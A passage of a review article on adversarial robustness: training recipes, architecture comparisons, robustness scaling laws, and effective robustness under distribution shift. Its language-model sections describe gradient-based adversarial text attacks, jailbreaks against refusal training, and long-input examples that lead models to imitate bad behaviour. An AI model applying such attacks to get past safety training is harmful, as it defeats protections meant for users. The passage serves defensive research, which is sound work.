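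A weak attack can distort comparisons between networks because it overestimates the robustness of some more than others. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested a method that cuts short the attack used during training. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one version of the method raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 86.6%, while robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell only from 53.6% to 53.2%. Under AutoAttack, however, robust accuracy fell from 48.5% to 46.0%.

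### A small setting that changes the ranking

Pang and colleagues also compared the training recipes of 21 published CIFAR-10 defences. These used 30 to 300 epochs, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and three different values of weight decay. Weight decay had one of the largest effects. In a wide 34-layer ResNet, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2%. Clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so a single setting can make two networks with nearly the same clean accuracy differ greatly in robustness.

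Differences in weight decay also complicate the comparison of TRADES with plain adversarial training. The choice of checkpoint had already created much of TRADES's apparent advantage. The original TRADES recipe used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues ran both methods with both values on the same architecture, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
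|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

TRADES is ahead of plain training in both rows, but plain training at the higher weight decay beats TRADES at the lower one by 1.3 points. The table gives one value per setting, without a spread across seeds, so the size of TRADES's lead is less certain than the effect of weight decay.

Training settings can also change geometry, as weight decay did in the transformers that Stevinson and colleagues studied. Pang and colleagues plotted slices through the space around test images and found that higher weight decay moved the decision boundary further from those images.

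### Transformers against convolutional networks

Early studies reported that vision transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) noticed that these studies often compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to a transformer with about 86 million that was trained differently. They instead trained DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, and a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs each on ImageNet. Their clean accuracy was almost identical, at 76.8% and 76.9%.

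After adversarial training at 4/255, the transformer was still more accurate than the ResNet under AutoAttack, at 35.5% to 26.4%. The researchers then replaced the ResNet's ReLU with GELU, the smooth activation function that the transformer already used. Earlier work had found that ReLU weakens adversarial training because its gradient jumps at zero. With GELU, the ResNet also reached 35.5%, so the transformer's nine-point advantage had come from its activation function, which any convolutional network can adopt.

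Another gap came from data augmentation. In a test where the attacker pastes textured patches onto an image, the ordinarily trained transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet 19.7%. But only the transformer had trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Training the ResNet with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding a second augmentation method raised it to 52.4%.

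A matched comparison can use a different training recipe for each network. Adversarial training of the ResNet collapsed with the transformer's optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, and the ResNet's recipe lowered the transformer's robust accuracy under PGD by 8.4 points. If Bai and colleagues had used either recipe for both networks, they would have handicapped one of them. Finding a good recipe for each is fairer, but researchers must still decide how hard to search, and they can easily spend more effort on a design they favour.

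The tie also depends on the attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) tested a transformer and a ResNet from that study against perturbations of limited overall length, a type neither network had seen in training. The transformer had 41.4% robust accuracy and the ResNet 18.2%. The training recipes differed in optimiser and augmentation, so this gap may not be due to architecture either.

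Matching the recipes did not remove the transformer's lead on natural distribution shift. With the best recipe Bai and colleagues found for it, the ResNet scored 6.3% on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, compared with 12.2% for the transformer. They attributed the lead to self-attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different patches. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) then built convolutional networks without attention that were at least as robust as transformers. They cut the input image into patches, enlarged the filters, and removed some activation and normalisation layers.

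### What changed on ImageNet

Singh and colleagues found that which architecture was more robust depended on the training recipe. They improved adversarial training in stages for several networks, including a transformer (ViT-S) and a modern convolutional network (ConvNeXt-T). The versions compared here both begin with a few small convolutional layers instead of cutting the image directly into patches. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and each row adds a change to the one above.

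| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 49.5% | 48.1% |

The convolutional network leads in the first row and the last two, and the transformer leads in the second. A study that stopped at the second row could have concluded that transformers are more robust. The full recipe added 12 to 14 points to each network, much more than the gap between them at any stage. Differences between modestly trained networks may therefore depend more on how much a weak recipe hurts each design than on which design is better with a good one.

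The effect of one training setting can depend on another. Heavy augmentation added 5.3 points to this ConvNeXt when training began from an ordinarily trained network, but training a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights failed. Someone who tested augmentation only from random weights would have rejected one of the most useful parts of the final recipe.

Singh and colleagues write that some conclusions from an earlier study by Mo and colleagues, which used only CIFAR-10 and the small dataset Imagenette, did not carry over to ImageNet. They identify one, that longer adversarial training does not improve robustness. On ImageNet, training for 300 epochs instead of 50 improved the robustness of all six of their networks, by 2.0 to 5.7 percentage points. The two versions of ConvNeXt-T gained least. The largest gain, from 38.5% to 44.2%, was in a convolutional network that processes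 patches at a single resolution, as a transformer does.

The dataset alone may not explain this reversal. Singh and colleagues also used heavy augmentation, which makes the training images harder to fit and so leaves more to learn in later epochs. They kept the checkpoint that was most robust on separate validation images, so a late decline in robustness would not affect the final model. Without these measures, longer training can still reduce robustness on ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues observed robust overfitting. The CIFAR-10 conclusion therefore does not hold in general, but concluding that longer training helps on ImageNet would be too broad.

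Findings about individual settings did not fully transfer either. Lowering weight decay substantially reduced robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pang and colleagues. When Singh and colleagues cut it to a tenth of their default on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T lost only 0.3 points, but raising it tenfold reduced robust accuracy from 47.5% to 27.5%. The two groups used different optimisers, so their weight-decay values are not directly comparable. GELU, which greatly helped the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, slightly reduced the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, from 53.6% to 52.2% under PGD. Softplus, another smooth function, raised it to 54.3%. Pang and colleagues had warned that their conclusions might not hold on other datasets.

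One CIFAR-10 finding did hold on ImageNet. Mo and colleagues saw no benefit from starting adversarial training with a network pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet instead of the standard one. Singh and colleagues made the same comparison for robust ImageNet classifiers, and using the larger version changed robust accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.2 points.

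## Does adversarial robustness improve as models grow?

Enlarging a network with ordinary training often makes it more accurate without making it harder to attack. With adversarial training, larger models and more data raise robust accuracy in both image classifiers and language models. These gains are slow and take a lot of computation, and one forecast puts the ceiling on robust accuracy for image classifiers near 90%.

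### The claimed conflict between accuracy and robustness

Some early papers argued that accuracy and robustness conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller perturbations were generally enough to fool the more accurate ones. Architecture affected robustness more than size did. None of the networks was trained to resist attacks, so the comparison does not show how robust stronger networks become with such training.

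*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) seems to contradict this, since its fitted trend shows a network's failure rate falling by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But that rate is an average over tests such as random perturbations, masks and corrupted photographs, none of which appears to use a perturbation computed to fool the network. A network can do well on such tests and still be vulnerable to attack. The fully collapsed networks described earlier coped well with random noise but fell to zero accuracy under PGD.

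Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the conflict can be inherent in the data. An invented dataset of the kind they analysed shows how. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has two sorts of feature:

- One strong feature equals the class in 95% of examples and its opposite in the rest.
- Each of 400 weak features averages 0.2 times the class, with random noise of standard deviation 1.

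Averaging the weak features reduces the noise to 1/√400 = 0.05. The average is then centered at 0.2 on the correct side of zero, four standard deviations away, so a classifier that uses it is right more than 99.99% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.4 can shift the average from 0.2 to −0.2, which makes this classifier wrong almost every time. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

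More data or a larger network would not remove this conflict, because the most informative features are the fragile ones. Whether this is true of photographs has to be tested. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much clean accuracy 186 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench ranking lose compared with ordinary ones. For the 41 CIFAR-10 networks that could be compared with ordinary training of exactly the same architecture, the average loss was 7.9 points, the same as for the early CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The early estimate therefore still holds for a typical defended network, in both size and direction.

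### More data raises both

The strongest defended networks lose less clean accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 together with synthetic images generated by a diffusion model. With the original training images alone, a mid-sized transformer reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. When synthetic images made up 90% of the mix, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Both figures rose by about 17 points, so a lack of data caused much of the accuracy loss that had seemed to come from robustness.

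The same study also tested the trade-off directly. It used TRADES, which minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second measures how far the network's output for an attacked image differs from its output for the clean one (KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities). Raising β puts more weight on stability, which should increase robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues saw at most a slight trade-off of this kind between β = 2 and β = 3: clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.4%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.2% to 71.3%. From β = 3 to β = 6, both fell. The small differences in robust accuracy may be due to chance, but raising β over this range lowered clean accuracy with almost no gain in robust accuracy.

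Greater size and longer training also improved both figures at once.

| Vision transformer | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Large, about three times the parameters | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Base | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Tripling the number of epochs helped slightly more than tripling the number of parameters. Networks that improve through adversarial training therefore do not follow the pattern in the 2018 comparison of ordinary networks, where the more accurate network was generally easier to fool.

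Defending a network still usually lowers its accuracy. Bunzel found that no defended network was as accurate as the best ordinary one on any of the datasets, and only two were more accurate than an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, by 0.4 points each. But the gap is narrowing. On ImageNet, the average defended network was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary network in 2019 and about 14 points less accurate in 2024. These comparisons may understate how much accuracy the strongest defended networks lose, because those networks were trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images that might also improve an ordinary network.

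### A first scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from quantities such as network size, amount of data or computation. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to fit a scaling law. All were wide ResNets with 36 million to 266 million parameters. The runs also differed in training loss, activation function, number of attack steps, length of training and whether they used a million synthetic images.

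The researchers divided the range of training computation into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

accuracy = C × (computation)^α

They obtained α = 0.01, and the curve explained 76% of the variation. At that exponent, doubling the computation multiplies accuracy by 2^0.01, or about 1.007, which would raise a network's accuracy from 60% to 60.4%. A hundredfold increase, roughly the whole range of the study, would raise it to about 63%. Reaching 75% would take about five billion (1.25^100) times as much computation.

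One of their setups reached a robust accuracy of only 59.9%, although the published recipe it followed had reported 63.6%, and they could not find the cause. This is a reason for caution about the law, because it describes the recipes they ran, and better ones already existed.

### A law with a floor

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, included the amount and quality of data in their law. They trained wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. The researchers measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is 0 when they match. One of their fitted laws can be written as

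L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ/D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε

Here L is the TRADES loss on the test set, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become, although better images lower it.

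The researchers fitted the main constants to 40 runs with the best generator, and the two quality exponents to runs with three other generators. The law then closely predicted the losses for two generators they had left out, one of which produced worse images than any in the fit. The law fitted poorly when they included the worst generator, so they also developed a more complex version.

Bartoldson and colleagues then put the law to a more demanding test by using it to design new networks. The law implies that size and data should grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the computation, a network should have about nine times the parameters and train on about eleven times the images. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its training data. A network of 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the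 same computation, reached 71.59%. Another network, trained with more computation on 500 million images, reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy.

The new record is far higher than the earlier law predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate computation at about 7,822 × N × D operations. By that formula, the largest runs of Debenedetti and colleagues used roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, while the new record took more than 10²¹, at least 25 times as many. With an exponent of 0.01, the earlier law predicts a gain of about two points from that increase, but the two groups' best networks differ by 13.6 points. Larger and better synthetic datasets are the most likely reason. The earlier conclusion that robustness improves slowly with computation was right in direction, but its estimate of the rate did not carry over to a better training recipe.

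### The predicted ceiling

The new law also predicts limited gains in the long run. With images from one of the best generators, it predicts a loss of 0.61 at 10²⁵ operations, about 10,000 times the computation of the record network. The floor for those images is 0.56, so further computation could lower the loss by at most 0.05. With perfect synthetic images the floor would be 0.48, which the researchers convert to a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that reaching that accuracy would take 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available at the time.

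No network in the study came close to this floor, so the estimate of its height depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The more complex version of the law gives 0.52 instead of 0.48. A different architecture or training method could also have a different floor, just as the earlier law did not hold for a different recipe. The prediction is therefore best read as a limit on scaling up this method.

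To check the predicted ceiling independently, three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record-setting network had got wrong. The people averaged about 64% accuracy, about 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. If they classified all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling.

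Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters recognised the original class, or if one did with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, because the perturbation had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

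The close match at 90% could be partly a coincidence, since there were only three human raters, all of them colleagues, and the perturbations were aimed at the network rather than at people. But the invalid images are a real problem for the benchmark, because the stronger a network is, the more its robust accuracy reflects flaws in the test rather than the network's own weaknesses. Invalid images make up 7% of the test set, which hardly matters when a network fails on more than half of all attacked images, as the network of Mądry and colleagues did. However, they account for 28% of the record network's errors.

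### Current records

When Bunzel surveyed RobustBench in July 2026, its newest entry dated from 2024. The table shows the leading entry for each dataset, with other networks for comparison.

| Network | Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% (PGD) |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
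| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| RobustBench leader | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| RobustBench leader | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| RobustBench leader | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 29.5 points between 2017 and 2024 but has barely changed since. The CIFAR-10 leader is a wide ResNet with a robustness method applied after training, and it has the same depth and width as the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The transformer of Wu and colleagues is almost as robust and its clean accuracy is two points higher, though these figures come from their own evaluation. The ImageNet leader is a large transformer whose robust accuracy is almost 13 points higher than that of the best small network Singh and colleagues trained. The two differ in more than size, so the gap does not measure the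 effect of scale.

### Language models without a defence

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) examined the same question for language models. The researchers used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and models from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The Pythia models are weaker than current ones, but they share an architecture and a training dataset, which makes them well suited to comparing sizes.

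The researchers turned the models into classifiers by replacing the output layer and training them on 20,000 examples of a task. There were six tasks:

- recognising spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
- picking the more helpful of two replies
- picking the more harmless of two replies
- checking whether two passwords match
- deciding which of two words is longer

The classification tasks had clear right answers, and even the smallest model was accurate on most of them. A seventh task tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests.

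The attacks added a short piece of text to the input. One used random text, one used the model's gradients to choose the text, and one searched for effective text without gradients. The attack success rate was the share of examples that the model classified correctly before the attack but wrongly after it, which excludes mistakes the model made without an attack.

Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, clean accuracy rose from about 88% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but larger models were no more robust. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed, with smaller differences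 between sizes.

On the refusal task, robustness did rise steadily with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already been through safety training, from which larger models learn more per example. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a review and reanalysis of how safety properties change with size, cites an earlier result that fits this explanation. Among models of 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, those trained on human feedback were harder for human testers to break at larger sizes, while the others showed no trend. The early impression that larger language models are more robust therefore seems to hold only for models with safety training.

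### Adversarial training in language models

The trend became much clearer when Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacks to a pool, whether or not they had succeeded, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size.

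Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall, because each round takes more computation in a larger model. Canale estimated this effect for Pythia from the published data in a preregistered analysis. The computation needed to push attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computation. If the computation per example grows in proportion to N, the number of examples needed falls as N^(0.60 − 1) = N^−0.40, or by about 60% for every tenfold increase in size.

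Pretraining a model on a fixed dataset takes computation roughly proportional to N, so defence takes up a shrinking share of the total as models grow. But Canale notes that the training recipe varied with size, and makes no claim about the most capable current models. Canale also proves that if the computation needed for defence is really a sum of several power laws, a fit to small models underestimates the exponent for large ones, because the fastest-growing term eventually dominates.

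Larger models also generalised better from a strong defence to similar attacks, but size did not make up for training against a very different or weaker attack. When the attack text appeared in a slightly different position than in training, large models kept most of their robustness and small models kept much less. When it appeared in a very different position, no model reliably resisted. Training against the weak random attack helped small models resist the strong gradient attack more than it helped large ones.

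### Why a few sizes and one attack budget show little

A study that compares two or three models under one fixed attack can easily reach the wrong conclusion, partly because the trend across sizes is noisy. Someone who tested only the 124-million-parameter and 6.7-billion-parameter models on spam would have concluded that size makes models more vulnerable. Testing only the smallest and largest models on film reviews would have suggested the opposite.

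Another reason is that a larger model's apparent advantage depends on how much computation the attacker uses. In these experiments, the attack success rate rose smoothly with that computation. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the odds of success by ten, and that the odds of success on a large model are always a tenth of those on a small one.

| Attack computation | Success against small model | Success against large model |
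|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% |

The relationship between the two models is the same in every row. Yet both would look safe in a study that used the lowest budget and badly vulnerable in one that used the highest. The difference between them would look large only at the middle budget. Howe and colleagues chose a different attack strength for each task to avoid these extremes.

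An attack budget can also be fixed in steps or in computation. One attack step on the largest Pythia model takes about 1,500 times as much computation as on the smallest, because the computation needed to run a model grows roughly with its number of parameters. With equal computation, the attacker can take about 1,500 times as many steps against the smallest model. For this reason, the researchers also measured attack computation as a fraction of each model's pretraining computation. By that measure, larger models were usually harder to attack.

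### Attacker and defender computation

Defenders and attackers can both spend more, so Howe and colleagues asked how much extra computation an attacker needs to keep pace. For each model size, they plotted the attack computation that gives a 2% success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. A straight line with slope s on such a plot means

attack computation ∝ (defence computation)^s

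If the slope s is 1, the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does. In the main example, spam classification with Pythia, s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41% more compute each time the defender doubled its own. The defender did even worse when the attack differed from the one used in training.

However, the lines for larger models lay higher and further to the left, so an attacker needed more computation to overcome the same amount of defence. If this shift continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more computation than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this only as a possibility, since it extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested. The slope also doesn't show which side uses more computation in total. The defender trains a model once, whereas an attacker needs more computation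 for each new input but may need only one success.

### Newer and larger language models

Later work suggests that increasing a model's size makes attacks require more computation but does little to reduce their eventual success. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Breaking the larger models took up to 20 times as much computation with a gradient attack and 2.8 times as much with another method, but the final success rates were similar. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so much of the 20-fold increase may come from the extra computation each attempt requires. This would agree with Howe and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes required similar numbers of attack steps.

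The evidence on larger models is mixed. Canale's review lists one study that found no correlation, within model families of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, between size and resistance to jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model ignore its safety training). Another found that larger models needed fewer examples of bad behaviour in a long input before they imitated it, because they were better at learning from the input. Most of the comparisons in the review cover only two to five sizes, and many stop at 70 billion parameters, so they have the same weaknesses as the small comparisons above.

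A model can also use more computation when it answers, for example by reasoning longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can make a model considerably more robust if its training taught it to apply security instructions to attacked inputs. Better performance on clean inputs did not necessarily improve performance under attack. The paper also cites concurrent work in which longer reasoning increased the risk when the attacker could see the reasoning or the model acted autonomously.

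## Do stronger networks cope differently with natural changes in the data?

Stronger networks generally classify images more accurately than modest ones under natural distribution shift, such as when photographs come from a new place, time or camera. On many datasets, however, the improvement is about what their accuracy on unshifted data predicts, so results from modest networks carry over well to stronger ones.

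### One line for weak and strong networks

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. One of the test sets, ImageNetV2, is a newer collection of photographs made by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. All 78 networks with standard training were less accurate on it than on the original test set. Plotted against each other, the two accuracies fell almost exactly on a line.

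The line is straight only if the axes are rescaled. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so five more points mean something different at 50% than at 90%. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), stretches the scale near both ends. (The probit has nearly the same effect. It converts a share p into a position on the bell curve.) Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the fitted line as

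logit(accuracy on ImageNetV2) = 0.9225 × logit(accuracy on ImageNet) − 0.4896

which leads to these predictions:

| Accuracy on ImageNet | Predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 38.0% | 12.0 |
| 70% | 57.2% | 12.8 |
| 90% | 82.3% | 7.7 |

A network with 90% accuracy loses fewer points than one with 70%, but both follow the same rule. So a smaller drop doesn't by itself show that a stronger network has a special kind of robustness.

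*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding with more than 3,000 trained models. On CIFAR-10 and a remake of its test set, methods as simple as logistic regression fell on the same line as modern networks, and the line explained 99.7% of the variation. Changing a network's size, stopping its training after any epoch or training it on as little as 1% of the images only moved it along the same line. The fit was similarly close for satellite photographs from later years.

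Miller and colleagues also show how such a line can arise. Suppose that the inputs of two classes scatter around the centres μ and −μ with noise of size σ, and that a linear classifier has weights θ of length 1. Then

probit(ordinary accuracy) = θ · μ / σ

Now let the shift change the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise to γσ. Substituting these values gives

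probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ordinary accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ · Δ

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so the last term is close to zero. All classifiers then lie on a line with slope α/γ. An attacker instead chooses Δ to point against θ, which makes the last term large and different for each network. This helps explain why networks with equal ordinary accuracy can differ so much in adversarial robustness.

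### Robustness beyond the prediction

The fitted line gives effective robustness an exact value: accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts. Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, provide a useful example. They trained ViT-22B on about 4 billion images from JFT, a Google collection, and matched its labels to the ImageNet classes. Before any training on ImageNet itself, the network scored 78.5% on ImageNet and 72.5% on ImageNetV2. Using the line above:

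1. logit(0.785) = 1.295
2. 0.9225 × 1.295 − 0.4896 = 0.705
3. Converting 0.705 back from the logit scale gives a predicted accuracy of 66.9%.
4. Effective robustness is 72.5 − 66.9 = 5.6 percentage points.

Values this high are rare. Taori and colleagues found that, among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and the best was only 2.1 points above the line. Extra data did not always put a network above the line, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it.

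Robustness to artificial disturbances also poorly predicted robustness to natural changes. Across the networks without standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks. Adversarially trained networks did show effective robustness when tested on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, and in one dataset they lost on average 6.7 points less accuracy than predicted. But their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than their undefended counterpart.

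### Where the line breaks down

The relation fails for some kinds of data. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from another hospital. Networks with 95% ordinary accuracy scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on the new samples. On CIFAR-10 images with random pixel noise, the line explained 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the original images, in agreement with the theory.

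Pretraining can also move networks to a different line. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, but on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, pretrained networks stayed on the original line after fine-tuning. So whether a line fitted to modest networks applies to pretrained ones depends on the task.

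When accuracy on ImageNet-A is plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, the trend bends sharply instead of following a line, because ImageNet-A includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The fine-tuned ViT-22B reaches about 88%, although tests of only modest networks would have suggested almost no progress. The way the photographs were selected may also explain some of the transformer's lead over a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A in the earlier comparison.

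Recent work mostly supports the view that a network's ordinary accuracy is central to how well it copes with natural changes in the data. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on image changes of gradually increasing strength. Larger versions of one transformer lost less accuracy, but after the researchers removed the effect of ordinary accuracy, the correlation between size and accuracy on the changed images was −0.36, so the extra parameters helped only by making the network more accurate in general.

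In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), performance on text tasks explained 92.4% of the variation in how consistently models answered, though some of that relationship may come from differences between easy and hard datasets. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which tests 56 image classifiers, detection of unfamiliar inputs improved with accuracy up to the level of a standard ResNet-50 (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Most of the networks below that level were adversarially trained, so the change may reflect training method as much as accuracy. According to *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, uncurated text embeddings can lead to spurious predictions of performance when the data shift.

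### A peak halfway through fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and JFT-pretrained networks on ImageNet. For shifted data, they used a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, ImageNetV2, and two collections of less typical images. Of these two, ImageNet-R contains paintings and sculptures, and ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes.

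Effective robustness started near zero, rose to a peak and then declined. By the end of training, it had almost disappeared on ImageNetV2 and the CIFAR-10 remake, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random starting weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage. The pattern hardly depended on the learning rate, the loss function or whether the researchers trained the whole network or only its last layer.

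Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining datasets generally produced higher peaks. Someone who looked only at finished networks would therefore miss most of the benefit of pretraining by this measure.

The comparison networks all misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. At its peak, the best network classified about a tenth of these correctly, or 237 images. Andreassen and colleagues inspected all 237 and saw no pattern. They suggest that pretraining on varied data changes which images are difficult for a network.

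### Accuracy, forgetting or the measure?

Effective robustness fell even though fine-tuning raised accuracy on both test sets, because the predicted accuracy on shifted data rose faster than the actual accuracy. After fine-tuning at a resolution of 384 pixels, ViT-22B scored 90.4% on ImageNet and 84.3% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 83.0% on ImageNetV2, so effective robustness fell from 5.6 points to 1.3, although accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by almost 12 points.

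The measure itself produces part of the peak. Andreassen and colleagues calculated the effective robustness of an imaginary network that loses no accuracy under shift. This equals the number of points lost in the table above, which is 2.5 at 10% accuracy, 12.8 at 70% and 7.7 at 90%. As its accuracy rose, the network would therefore appear to gain robustness and then lose it, even though it was perfectly robust throughout.

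A classifier can have high effective robustness and still be useless in practice. For example, one that tosses a coin for each image to choose between a 90% accurate network and a random guess would have about 45% accuracy on ImageNet and 41% on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts 34%. Its effective robustness would be about 7 points, more than that of ViT-22B before fine-tuning.

Andreassen and colleagues corrected for the shape of the curve by dividing effective robustness by the gap between the line and perfect robustness. This removed the peak, so the early rise comes largely from how effective robustness is measured. The corrected value still mostly fell during fine-tuning, so the later decline appears to be real. By the same calculation, ViT-22B closed about 48% of the gap before fine-tuning and 18% afterwards, though this comparison is approximate because the image resolution also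 changed.

The decline in effective robustness does not seem to come from the network forgetting ImageNet as it learns CIFAR-10. One ResNet-18 did lose ImageNet accuracy, which fell from 69% to 39% by the time CIFAR-10 accuracy reached 92%. But when Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, the network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet and its effective robustness still disappeared. The experiments that trained only the last layer are further evidence against forgetting, since all the pretrained features stayed fixed.

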